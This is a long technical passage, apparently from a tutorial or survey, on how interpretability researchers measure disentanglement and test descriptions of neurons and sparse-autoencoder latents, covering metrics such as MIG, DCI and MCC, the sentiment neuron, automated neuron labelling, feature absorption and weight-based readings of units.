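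The size of the shape in dSprites has six equally likely values, so its entropy is log₂ 6 ≈ 2.585 bits. Suppose the best latent variable shares 1.2 bits with size and the runner-up shares 0.3 bits. The gap is then (1.2 − 0.3)/2.585 ≈ 0.35. If no other variable shared any information with size, the gap would be only 1.2/2.585 ≈ 0.46, because the best variable leaves more than half of the uncertainty about size unresolved. If two variables each determined the size completely, the gap would be 0. The score for a whole model is the average over all factors.

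DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three properties that Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed to measure separately. The disentanglement part, which people usually mean by "the DCI score", looks at one latent variable at a time. One trains a predictor for each factor, with the whole code as input, and records how important each variable is for the prediction. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) gives the formula for P factors:

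$$D_k = 1 - \frac{H(\tilde{R}_k)}{\log P}, \qquad D = \sum_k \rho_k D_k$$

R̃<sub>k</sub> is the list of variable k's importances for the P factors, divided by their sum, and H is its entropy. The weight ρ<sub>k</sub> is the variable's share of all importance in the model. A variable that helps predict only one factor has D<sub>k</sub> = 1, and one that is equally important for all of them has D<sub>k</sub> = 0. With the five factors of dSprites, a variable with 90% of its importance for size and 10% for orientation has D<sub>k</sub> ≈ 0.80. If the split is 50–50, D<sub>k</sub> is still about 0.57, although neither "size" nor "orientation" alone would describe the variable.

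The MIG does not fall when one variable carries two factors, and DCI disentanglement does not fall when one factor is spread over two variables, a case that DCI completeness covers. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) compares two models of Shapes3D whose traversals look about equally clean. The first has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI score of 0.77. The second has a MIG of 0.33 and a DCI score of 0.94, so the two scores rank the models in opposite order.

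Naming a particular variable requires the table of values behind the average, with an entry for each variable-factor pair. But these values depend on how they are estimated. For one Shapes3D model in the same study, object color and object size appeared to be the most entangled factors when measured by the predictor's importances, but azimuth and wall color did when measured by mutual information.

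Both scores measure association, since they compare the encoder's output with the stored factors without steering the latent variables. The β-VAE score does involve an intervention, but only on the factors of the images.

### The study of 12,000 models

The impossibility theorem leaves open whether existing methods happen to have biases that suit common data. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE, each with a different addition to the training objective. β-VAE and AnnealedVAE limit the information in the code, and AnnealedVAE relaxes the limit during training so the model can learn factors one at a time. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalize total correlation, a measure of the dependence among all latent variables. DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II push the covariances between latent variables towards zero.

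Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models by running each of the six methods at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds, on seven data sets. The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Every model had ten latent variables and the same network architecture. Four of the data sets were dSprites and three variants of it, which had random colors, a noisy background, or patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* as background. The others were Shapes3D and two sets of objects seen from different angles, Cars3D and SmallNORB. The researchers scored every model with six metrics, including the MIG and DCI.

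#### Method, settings and seed

On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed explained the remaining 41%. In many cases, a good run with a bad setting scored higher than a bad run with a good setting.

The figures behind these averages differ widely between data sets. Method and strength together explained 88% of the variance in the MIG on SmallNORB but 29% on the noisy version of dSprites, where most of the variation was therefore luck. The figures also depend on the six strengths the researchers chose in advance. Still, a clean traversal from a single run is weak evidence about what a method usually produces.

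#### Picking a good model without labels

A training run that happened to separate the factors well would be good enough if one could identify it. Locatello and colleagues first tried quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, the Kullback–Leibler term and the total correlation, but none consistently correlated with the disentanglement scores.

They then tested whether good settings transfer. They took the settings that scored best for one seed and compared a new run at those settings with a randomly chosen model. The new run did at least as well 80.7% of the time on the same data set and metric, 59.3% on a different data set, and 54.9% when the metric was also different, which is not much better than chance. Settings did transfer well between dSprites and its colored variant, whose images differ little. Even when a setting transfers, it can't be used to predict which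 seeds will do well.

#### Sampled codes and mean codes

During training, a VAE's decoder receives a random sample from the encoder's distribution, but researchers who score or interpret the code usually use the mean. Locatello and colleagues found that as the penalty of β-VAE or β-TCVAE grew stronger, the sampled variables generally became less dependent on each other, but the means became more dependent. DIP-VAE-I was the exception, because its penalty applies to the means directly.

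The encoder's noise can make sampled variables much less correlated than their means. Suppose the means of two variables each have variance 0.2 and a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.8 to each. The samples then have variance 1 and covariance 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so their correlation is only 0.18. A penalty on dependence between the samples would be small, even though the two means track nearly the same thing. Making the sampled variables independent therefore doesn't guarantee that each mean can be interpreted as a separate feature.

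#### A hundred labels

A few labels are enough to solve much of the selection problem. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained over 52,000 models on four of these data sets. In one part of the study, they ranked models by MIG and DCI scores computed from 100 labelled images (about 0.01% of the data for dSprites), then compared that ranking with one based on 10,000 other images. The two rankings generally agreed well.

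Using labels to choose among finished models still worked when the researchers reduced each factor to at most five values, or gave every label a 10% chance of being random. Labelling only two of the factors hurt more, though the correlation with the final scores stayed high. The researchers advise labelling many factors roughly instead of a few precisely. Adding 100 labels to the training objective worked better than using them only for selection.

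A ranking based on labels can show that one model is probably better than another without showing whether a given variable in the better model stands for a single factor. *A Sober Look* found that scores computed from 100 images were much less stable than scores from 10,000.

### When the factors vary together

In all the data sets so far, every factor varies independently of the others, but real properties rarely do. Träuble, Creager and colleagues give the example of height and foot length in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2020). People can imagine a tall person with small feet, but data on real people contain few such examples for a model to learn from.

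The usual VAE prior draws all latent variables independently. If height and foot length each had their own variable, the model would combine any height with any foot length, including pairs that hardly occur in the data. Träuble and colleagues prove, under some smoothness conditions, that a model with an independent prior can match data with correlated factors exactly only if its code mixes those factors. The entangled code therefore fits such data better than the disentangled one, whereas in the impossibility theorem the two fit equally well.

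To see how trained models behave, they made two factors vary together and left the rest independent. The strength of the link depends on a number σ, which measures how far the factors stray from a straight line, relative to their range. A σ of 0.2 is a tight link. They trained 2,880 models without supervision, using the same six methods, and computed how hard each pair of factors was to separate in the code. Higher scores mean more entanglement:

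| Images | Linked factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No link | Median of other pairs at σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Object size and azimuth | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites | Orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D (photographs of a robot arm) | The arm's two degrees of freedom | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

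The effect is large in Shapes3D and small in the other two sets, where the pair was already about as entangled as other pairs even without a link. In the strongly linked Shapes3D models, one latent variable typically changed size and azimuth together, along the line that the data follow, and a second changed them in opposite directions, across that line. The equivalent for people's height and foot length would be one variable for overall body size and another for foot size relative to height. Both are easy to describe, but neither represents height or foot length by itself.

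An overall score can miss that a model mixes two factors. The model that Träuble and colleagues examined most closely had the best DCI score of the 180 trained on the strongly correlated Shapes3D data, but its code still mixed size and azimuth. It separated all the other factors well, so this one pair had little effect on the average.

The model retained the information about the two factors. It could encode and reconstruct combinations that never occurred in training, such as a large object at a small azimuth, and their codes fell where one would expect from the pattern of the codes for familiar combinations. The only problem was that the axes of the code did not line up with the factors.

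A small number of labels for the two factors is enough to repair much of this problem. Träuble and colleagues identified the two latent variables involved, fitted a linear regression to predict size and azimuth from them, and replaced them with the predictions. At σ = 0.2, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 with 100 labels and to 0.15 with 10,000. At σ = 0.4, 100 labels lowered it from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the 0.08 of the other pairs. Linear regression can fail if a factor has no natural order, as with colors, or if the mixture involves more than two variables.

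The repaired coordinates are weighted mixes of the original latent variables, so each one is a direction in latent space. They are useful for steering and measurement, but they don't make the model's learned variables any easier to name.

Another remedy works during training and needs no labels. Träuble and colleagues gave the model pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor, without indicating which one. The training method estimates which latent variables the two images share and gives those variables the same values for both images. The resulting models often reached a perfect DCI score, even when the factors were tightly linked and the link was also present in the pairs.

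### Unused variables and split factors

A model with ten latent variables and five factors to learn has more variables than it needs. Because the loss penalizes a variable for carrying information, training can make the encoder's distribution for an unneeded variable match the prior for every image, and the decoder then learns to ignore that variable. Traversing it produces a row of nearly identical images.

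Unused latent variables can distort a score that does not account for them. The FactorVAE metric selects the variable that changes least when one factor is held fixed, so it would select a variable that never changes for every factor. Locatello and colleagues therefore exclude any variable whose mean has a variance below 0.05 across images. The MIG and DCI need no such rule in principle, because an unused variable shares no information with any factor and has no importance for predicting one.

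A model with spare variables can also split one factor across several of them. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) found that training a model to reconstruct its inputs may fail to disentangle the factors when the code has too many dimensions. Sometimes a split is the natural way to represent a factor, as with an angle. An angle returns to its starting point after a full turn, so a single number that tracks it has to jump. The two rotation variables that Higgins and colleagues found in β-VAE avoid the jump by following the angle's cosine and sine.

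Neither of these variables determines the angle by itself. The cosine, for example, is 0.5 at both 60 and 300 degrees. If all angles are equally common, the cosine and sine share the same amount of information with the angle, so the MIG for rotation is 0. The DCI disentanglement score can still be perfect, because each variable helps to predict only rotation. The two variables represent rotation together, but a metric that compares single variables with single factors cannot measure this.

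### When a code has many more units than factors

Sparse autoencoders have tens of thousands of latents, and researchers often have only a few hundred labelled examples. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, studied what happens to the usual metrics under these conditions. They computed codes from known factors with fixed formulas instead of training encoders, so they knew in advance what a correct score would be.

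Besides DCI, they tested the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with a different unit so that the correlations are as high as possible, then averages those correlations. The MCC is the most common choice in this field. Of 62 papers they reviewed on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA, 25 used the MCC and 2 used DCI.

Some of the wrong scores are too low. When Joshi and colleagues split every factor over several units, the factors could still be recovered perfectly from the units together, and DCI stayed near 1. But the MCC was about 0.85 with two units per factor and about 0.65 with ten.

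Other scores are too high, which is more dangerous for someone hoping to confirm a reading. In one test where every unit was a linear mixture of several factors, the DCI score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten. This may be because a large collection of random mixtures contains some close to a single factor, and the predictor relies on those. The MCC can also be too high when factors are missing. A code that kept one factor out of ten got a perfect score, because the MCC includes only the pairs that can be formed.

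The MCC can even be high for pure noise. With as many units as factors, and half as many units as labelled examples, random numbers reached 0.83. The cause is the search for the best match. The correlation between a random unit and a factor in n examples is typically around 1/√n, but the best of m random units will do better, by an amount that grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}.$$

For a layer with 4,096 units, this is about 0.18 with 500 examples and 0.58 with 50. Anyone who searches a large model for "the unit that correlates best with smiling" faces the same problem, whether or not they compute an MCC. Joshi and colleagues recommend calculating every metric on a random code with the same numbers of units and examples, to show how much of a score chance would produce.

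The metric R², which is the share of the variation in the factors that a predictor can explain from the whole code, resisted noise well. But it doesn't help determine what a single unit means, because a code of width and height can have the same R² as a code of size and aspect ratio.

Joshi and colleagues built these codes to expose weaknesses, and they do not establish how often trained encoders produce similar ones. The calculation about noise applies either way, because it concerns the number of units and examples, not how the units were produced.

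### From toy images to photographs

Locatello and colleagues note that their data are easier than real-world data, because most of the images are synthetic and each dataset has a small number of discrete, independent and uniformly distributed factors. Even modest steps towards realism caused problems. With patches of *The Scream* behind the dSprites shapes, for example, the models' reconstructions omitted the shape entirely, so no latent variable could have controlled it properly.

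A score also depends on which factors are labelled. If rectangles are labelled with width and height, a code of size and aspect ratio would score badly, although both of its variables have clear meanings. A variable can also follow a property that nobody labelled, as when InfoGAN, trained on a set of 3D faces, learned a variable that changes a face from wide to narrow. The list of factors is complete for dSprites, because the program that drew the images used no others. With photographs, however, a unit that matches the smiling label on every image might also follow the lighting, the camera or the occasion, and a score computed from the available labels would not show it.

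Success on toy images shows that a training method can give single factors their own variables under favorable conditions. It does not establish that a particular unit in a model of photographs represents a single factor, since attributes in photographs are correlated, as smiling and gender are in CelebA. Researchers can use labels for a few hundred photographs to test whether such a unit follows an attribute, but only for the attributes they labelled. To separate two attributes that usually occur together, they need enough examples of the rare exceptions, such as short people with large feet.

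## Evidence from the inputs that activate a unit

Without a list of the true factors, researchers often start from a unit and look for what its most activating inputs have in common.

### From examples to a description

For a unit in a language model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record the unit's activation at every token.
2. Collect the passages with the highest activations, called the top-activating examples, and guess a description that fits them, such as "mentions of coffee".
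3. Use the description to predict the unit's activation on fresh passages, which played no part in the guess.
4. Compare the predictions with the actual activations.

An interpretation needs to be tested on fresh passages because almost any twenty passages have something in common. The fresh passages should cover the unit's whole range, from strong activation to none. If a unit is active on 50,000 tokens, the top 20 examples are only 0.04% of them, and the rest may look quite different.

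A description can fail in two ways. The unit may be silent on inputs that fit the description, or active on inputs that don't. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measure these errors separately. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the unit, and recall is the share of inputs activating the unit that fit the description. (Someone who treats the unit as a detector of the feature would swap the two names.)

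Suppose we test the description "mentions of coffee" on 1,000 passages:

| | Unit active | Unit silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions coffee | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Does not mention coffee | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The precision is 60/100 = 0.60 and the recall is 60/80 = 0.75. The description correctly predicts whether the unit is active in 940 of the 1,000 passages, but that figure is misleading because predicting that the unit is never active would be correct for 920.

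Suppose that the 20 strongest activations all occur in passages about coffee. Someone who looks only at these sees a perfect match. The 40 coffee passages that don't activate the unit can't appear among the top examples, and the 20 active passages without coffee don't appear because their activations are too weak. Finding the first kind of error requires choosing inputs that fit the description, and finding the second requires choosing inputs that activate the unit, including those that activate it weakly.

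### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) gave one of the best-known readings of a single neuron in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a language model only to predict the next byte (usually one character) in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model, a recurrent network with 4,096 units, read text in order and updated a list of numbers as it went.

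The researchers began by training a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the 4,096 values at the end of each review, rather than by looking at top-activating examples. They then checked which units contributed most, and one stood out. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, its values formed two separate humps, one for each kind of review. A single threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all the units. Chance can't explain such a match, because by the formula for random units in the previous section, the best of 4,096 would have a correlation of only about 0.05 with the labels of 6,920 sentences, the size of another data set in the study.

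Radford and colleagues then generated reviews with the unit fixed at 1 or −1. At 1, the model produced praise, including a review that called a hammock the best ever. At −1 it produced complaints, though some contained positive sentences, and one opened with "Great little item." The researchers suggest that this may reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star. There was therefore evidence that the sentiment neuron controlled the sentiment of generated text as well as being associated with sentiment.

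Radford and colleagues also concluded that this one number held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested that claim by training classifiers on different sets of neurons from the same model. The table gives their accuracy in percent on IMDB and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews:

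| Neurons available to the classifier | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs made almost no difference to its performance. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained SST classifiers on 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons, and most of them beat the classifier that used the sentiment neuron alone. Although this compares 100 neurons with one, it shows that the neuron is a good indicator of sentiment but that a lot of information about sentiment lies elsewhere in the model. The experiment does not show whether the language model needs the neuron to write reviews, because the researchers left the language model itself intact.

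Another of their tests raises doubts about what "sentiment" means here. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST sentence cut the all-neuron classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%, and adding "Terrible" cut it to 72.16%. On the longer IMDB reviews, accuracy held up with one extra word but not with ten. Because the classifier used all neurons, these results don't isolate the sentiment neuron. But Radford and colleagues had already described that neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment, and "the sentiment of the latest text" may describe it better than "the sentiment of the review".

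Researchers have since looked for sentiment in directions as well as in single neurons. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction captures most of the sentiment in a range of language models.

### When the data set determines the description

Most tests of the sentiment neuron used reviews, the kind of text the model was trained on. A description that holds for one kind of text can fail for another. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, a language model from Google. Single neurons and directions in BERT's internal representations appeared to encode one simple concept but encoded something far more complex, and the apparent concept could change with the data set. They attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of those representations and partly to the data, since each common text collection covers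 only a small part of the range of possible English sentences.

Suppose a unit's activation rises with how formal a passage is and also with how much it concerns medicine. In a collection of news reports, which are all about equally formal, the top examples would be about medicine. In a collection of medical texts, from journal articles to patients' forum posts, they would be the most formal ones. A description based on either set of examples would pass a test on fresh passages from the same collection but fail on the other collection. Testing on fresh passages from the same collection is therefore not enough, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a description on several data sets.

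In 2026, researchers argued that most neurons in language models are readable after all. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomed the work but asked which prompts and documents the researchers had used. The author proposes testing descriptions of neurons on unusual inputs, such as nonsense text, malicious prompts and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. Such inputs matter if these descriptions are meant to predict behavior that nobody has seen yet.

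### Automated descriptions

Reading examples by hand is too slow for models with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* automated the procedure for all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron from examples of its activity, then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other passages from the description alone. Each description was scored by the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

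The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 neurons with a description that scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI noted that most of those neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did. Some neurons may have no good short description, because they are polysemantic or respond to something people have no word for.

High scores were not reliable either. Huang and colleagues took 300 of the descriptions that scored at least 0.8 and tested each with two sets of sentences. For the first set, a language model wrote sentences containing words and phrases that fit the description. For the second, the researchers searched a large text collection for passages that activated the neuron, and the language model judged whether they fit the description. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. For example, a neuron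 described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

OpenAI's score could miss such errors because of how it chose its examples. Huang and colleagues explain that it used ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half of what it covers, so its precision is 0.5 on a test with equal numbers of both years. The five top passages all contain "2000" and reveal no error. A random passage reveals one only if it contains "2001". If a share p of all passages do, the chance that at least one of the five does is

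$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p.$$

With one such passage in a thousand, this is about 0.5%, so the description would nearly always get a perfect score.

Automation has since improved in scale and method. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source system that describes SAE latents, which can number in the millions, and scores the descriptions. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides a polysemantic neuron's activity into groups with different meanings, describes each group, and revises the descriptions after checking them against actual activations. Its descriptions match activations considerably better than those written in one attempt. *Automating interpretability with agents* gives a language model tools to investigate an SAE latent over several rounds. The agent samples the whole range of activations and looks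 for inputs that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the latent.

These methods correct known faults in the 2023 procedure, but scoring remains a problem. *How a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* compares labels from activating examples with labels from another source and finds that both score close to chance on three benchmarks. It concludes that either the labels or the benchmarks are at fault. High scores can also be misleading, since descriptions have scored well even on networks that had learned nothing.

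### The coffee latent and the coffins

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) compares automated descriptions of individual SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B with how those latents behave. It uses a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers.

Some descriptions fit their latents well. A latent in layer 18 described as "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on "coffee" and "espresso", and on coffee terms in German and Japanese. The researchers wrote sentences at four levels of relatedness to coffee, and the latent's activation was stronger at each higher level. Increasing the latent's value made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

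In layer 29, a latent described as "references to coffee" was active on the word piece "coff", including in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. Without steering, the model wrote about a coffin, but when they steered the latent strongly downwards, it used words such as "casket" instead. The steering result therefore matched the inputs that activated the latent, and both contradicted its description. Another latent, supposedly about Morocco, was also active on "morsel" and "morals".

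The likely cause is that "coff" usually appears as part of "coffee" in ordinary text, so nearly all the top examples would be about coffee. Fresh passages from the same source might not reveal the mistake. If 99 of every 100 activations were on coffee, the description "references to coffee" would have a recall of 0.99, even though the latent would be responding to the letters "coff" rather than to coffee. To find the error, someone has to think of words such as "coffin" and test them.

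Context caused different errors. A latent described as "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not activate on the word "coffee" alone. It activated mainly after phrases such as "cup of" or "drank", even when the drink was poison. A latent described as about hazards and influential experiences also activated on "exposure" in photography. In the most extreme case, a latent described as "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" was active on 96.67% of all tokens. Even if one token in a hundred concerned climate change, the description's recall would be only about 1%.

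Small differences between descriptions were also a poor guide to differences between latents. Layer 18 had five latents whose descriptions mentioned coffee or cafés. The researchers chose ten words or phrases to fit each description, such as "WiFi" for café culture. The latent with the matching description was the most active for only two of the five lists.

These examples show that a unit can behave very differently from a plausible description of it. They do not show how often descriptions fail, because Ronge and colleagues chose the examples to test how far the method can be trusted.

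### Silence through feature absorption

A latent can also fail to activate on some inputs that clearly fit its description because another latent activates in its place. Researchers call this feature absorption, and it results from how SAEs are trained.

Suppose that a language model represents the word "espresso" as the sum of two directions, c for coffee in general and e for what is specific to espresso. Both have length 1 and are at right angles. An SAE could use two latents, each with an activation of 1. Its sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of the activations, would then be 2λ. But it could also learn a single espresso latent with the direction (c + e)/√2, which also has length 1. An activation of √2 gives

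$$\sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{c + e}{\sqrt{2}} = c + e,$$

the same result, with a penalty of only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors the second solution. The general coffee latent stays active on other coffee words but is silent on "espresso", because the specific latent already adds the coffee direction. SAEs that limit the number of active latents, instead of their sum, have a similar incentive, since one latent leaves room for another.

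The top examples of the general latent would still all be about coffee, so only a test that included "espresso" would show that the description had lost precision. Someone who used the latent to detect mentions of coffee would miss espresso, and someone who switched it off to remove coffee from the model would leave part of the concept in place.

Ronge and colleagues found a latent described as "words related to coffee" that was active on only two of the coffee terms they tried, "frappuccino" and "arabica". Absorption could explain why it was inactive on the rest, but the description may also be too broad. To tell which, one would have to check whether more specific latents add the coffee direction when the model reads the other words.

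### Describing outputs as well as inputs

Even perfect precision and recall would show only association. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The inputs are the same in both cases, so they can't show which effect the neuron has.

Huang and colleagues tested how neurons affect a model's output by replacing their values with values from a different input. On most of their tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions changed the output about as much as randomly chosen neurons. Neurons chosen because their activations closely matched the relevant words had much larger effects. Careful measurements of which inputs activate neurons can therefore help find neurons that affect the output, but this result was for groups of hundreds of neurons. They found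 no task in which changing a single neuron had the expected effect.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) also wrote descriptions from a unit's outputs. One method lists the tokens that the unit's direction promotes most. Another increases the unit's value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model then writes a description from the list. In one case, the activating inputs concerned competition in business and finance, while the outputs concerned war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest that the unit promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

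They tested the descriptions against both the units' inputs and their outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, another language model saw texts produced by steering three different units and picked the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

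Descriptions from top examples usually did better on the input test, and those from outputs did better on the output test, often by large margins (up to 15 to 30 percentage points). Combining the sources generally worked best. For Gemma-2, a small language model from Google, combined descriptions beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests. But the input test is lenient. The incomplete description "references to coffee" would easily pass it for the "coff" latent, because sentences about coffee activate the latent and neutral sentences rarely mention coffins.

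Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 SAE latents:

| Relation between the input and output descriptions | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| They are similar | 41% |
| They cover different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The output description is a more general version of the input description | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

In most cases, therefore, the input description alone would have missed something about the output. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so the proportions may differ for latents in general.

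Output descriptions can also reveal gaps in the data. Researchers call a latent "dead" if no text in their collection activates it, and in some SAEs for Gemma-2, up to 29% of latents were dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested 1,850 of these with prompts based on the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in the MLP layers. For 73% of the latents they activated, a single token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough. The activated latents were not dead, but such short prompts do not show what role, if any, they have in ordinary text.

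## Evidence from a unit's weights

A unit's weights are numbers, adjusted during training, that set how strongly it and other units affect one another. Incoming weights determine what activates the unit, and outgoing weights determine what it adds to the next step of the computation. The weights are the same for every input, whereas a description based on activating inputs can change with the text that researchers happen to use. Anyone who has the model's files can inspect the weights without running the model, but using them to name the unit is easy only in simple networks.

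### A decoder made of gene lists

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA copies of each gene in a cell, which is a rough measure of how active the genes are. Svensson and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable factor models of single-cell RNA-seq via variational autoencoders*, trained VAEs on such counts, with a linear decoder in place of the usual deep network. In simplified form, the decoder gives every gene g a score and converts the scores into shares of the cell's RNA:

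$$s_g = \sum_k W_{gk}\, z_k, \qquad \text{share}_g = \frac{e^{s_g}}{\sum_h e^{s_h}}$$

Here z<sub>k</sub> is a latent variable and W<sub>gk</sub> is its weight for gene g, so each latent variable has one weight per gene. If a variable has a weight of 0.7 for gene A and −0.2 for gene B, raising the variable by 1 multiplies the ratio of A to B by e<sup>0.9</sup> ≈ 2.5. If biologists know that the genes with the highest weights take part in cell division, "cell division" is a natural name for the variable.

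With a deep decoder, the effect of one variable can depend on the values of the others, so a traversal is evidence only about the codes tried. With a linear decoder, a given change in one variable multiplies the ratio of gene A to gene B by the same factor in every cell, and the list of the variable's weights includes the side effects as well as the intended change. However, the genes' shares must add up to 1, so a gene with a weight of 0 loses some of its share when other genes gain.

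Svensson and colleagues reported that the simpler decoder was almost as accurate. It would do much worse on photographs, because a linear decoder can only add and subtract fixed images.

The list describes exactly what the variable does in this decoder, but the data may not determine the list. Rotating the code and adjusting W to match leaves every share unchanged, as with the two descriptions of the rectangles. The encoder's diagonal noise favors some axes over others, but if two patterns of gene activity have similar effects on the counts, another training run might divide the genes differently. The list also doesn't show how much the variable moves in practice. A variable with large weights has little effect if it stays between −0.1 and 0.1.

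### Directions from the first layer of a GAN

An image generator has many layers, so no single table of weights describes what a latent variable does to the picture. Shen and Zhou (2021), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, examine only the first layer. Their method is called SeFa, short for semantic factorization. The first layer multiplies the code z by a matrix A and adds a constant b. Moving the code a distance α in a direction n gives

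$$A(z + \alpha n) + b = (Az + b) + \alpha A n,$$

so the step changes the layer's output by αAn whatever the starting code. SeFa looks for the directions of length 1 that make this change largest. These are the eigenvectors of the matrix AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so.)

The small decoder from the discussion of VAEs, which turns (x, y) into (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y), can serve as an example:

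$$A^{\top}A = \begin{pmatrix} 50 & -4 \\ -4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are about 50.3 and 2.7. The eigenvector for the larger one is about (0.996, −0.084), which is nearly the x-axis. A step of length 1 in that direction changes the output by √50.3 ≈ 7.1, while the same step in the other direction changes it by √2.7 ≈ 1.6.

The calculation needs no images, labels or training, but it doesn't produce names for the directions. Shen and Zhou generated rows of images along each direction and named what they saw, such as a change in a face's pose or age. The naming therefore relies on the same kind of evidence as any traversal.

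A large eigenvalue is also weak evidence that a direction means anything to a person. It measures the change in the first layer's output, which later layers can amplify or cancel. Even a matrix of random numbers has such directions. The directions are always at right angles to each other, but the directions for attributes such as age and pose may not be. If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a slight change in the weights can rotate their directions into mixtures of each other. Each direction also usually combines many latent variables, so even a well-chosen name applies to the combination rather than to a single unit.

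### Reading a gated neuron

In many current language models, a neuron has two sets of incoming weights. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, compare these to readers of the residual stream and the outgoing weights to a writer. If x is the list of numbers that enters the MLP, the neuron computes

$$g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x, \qquad a = \text{SiLU}(g)\, u,$$

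and adds a·w<sub>out</sub> to the residual stream. The function SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e<sup>−g</sup>) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to 0 when g is large and negative.

Suppose the gate input g is 2 and the up-projection u is −3. Then SiLU(2) = 2/(1 + e<sup>−2</sup>) ≈ 1.76, and the activation is 1.76 × (−3) ≈ −5.3. The neuron adds −5.3 times its output vector. Other signs give quite different results:

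| Gate input g | Up-projection u | Activation a |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.3 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.7 |
| −2 | −3 | 0.7 |

The gate mostly determines whether the neuron is active, and the up-projection determines the sign of its activation when the gate is open. When the gate input is negative, the activation is usually small because SiLU never falls below about −0.28.

To read the output vector as words, researchers multiply it by the model's unembedding matrix, which converts the final residual stream into a score for every token. The result, called a vocabulary projection, lists how much an activation of 1 raises or lowers each token's score. Suppose the entry is 0.4 for "Mary" and −0.5 for "John". A negative activation reverses these effects, so at −5.3 the neuron lowers the score of "Mary" by about 2.1 and raises that of "John" by about 2.7. Someone who looked only at the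 top of the list would miss this and call it a "Mary" neuron.

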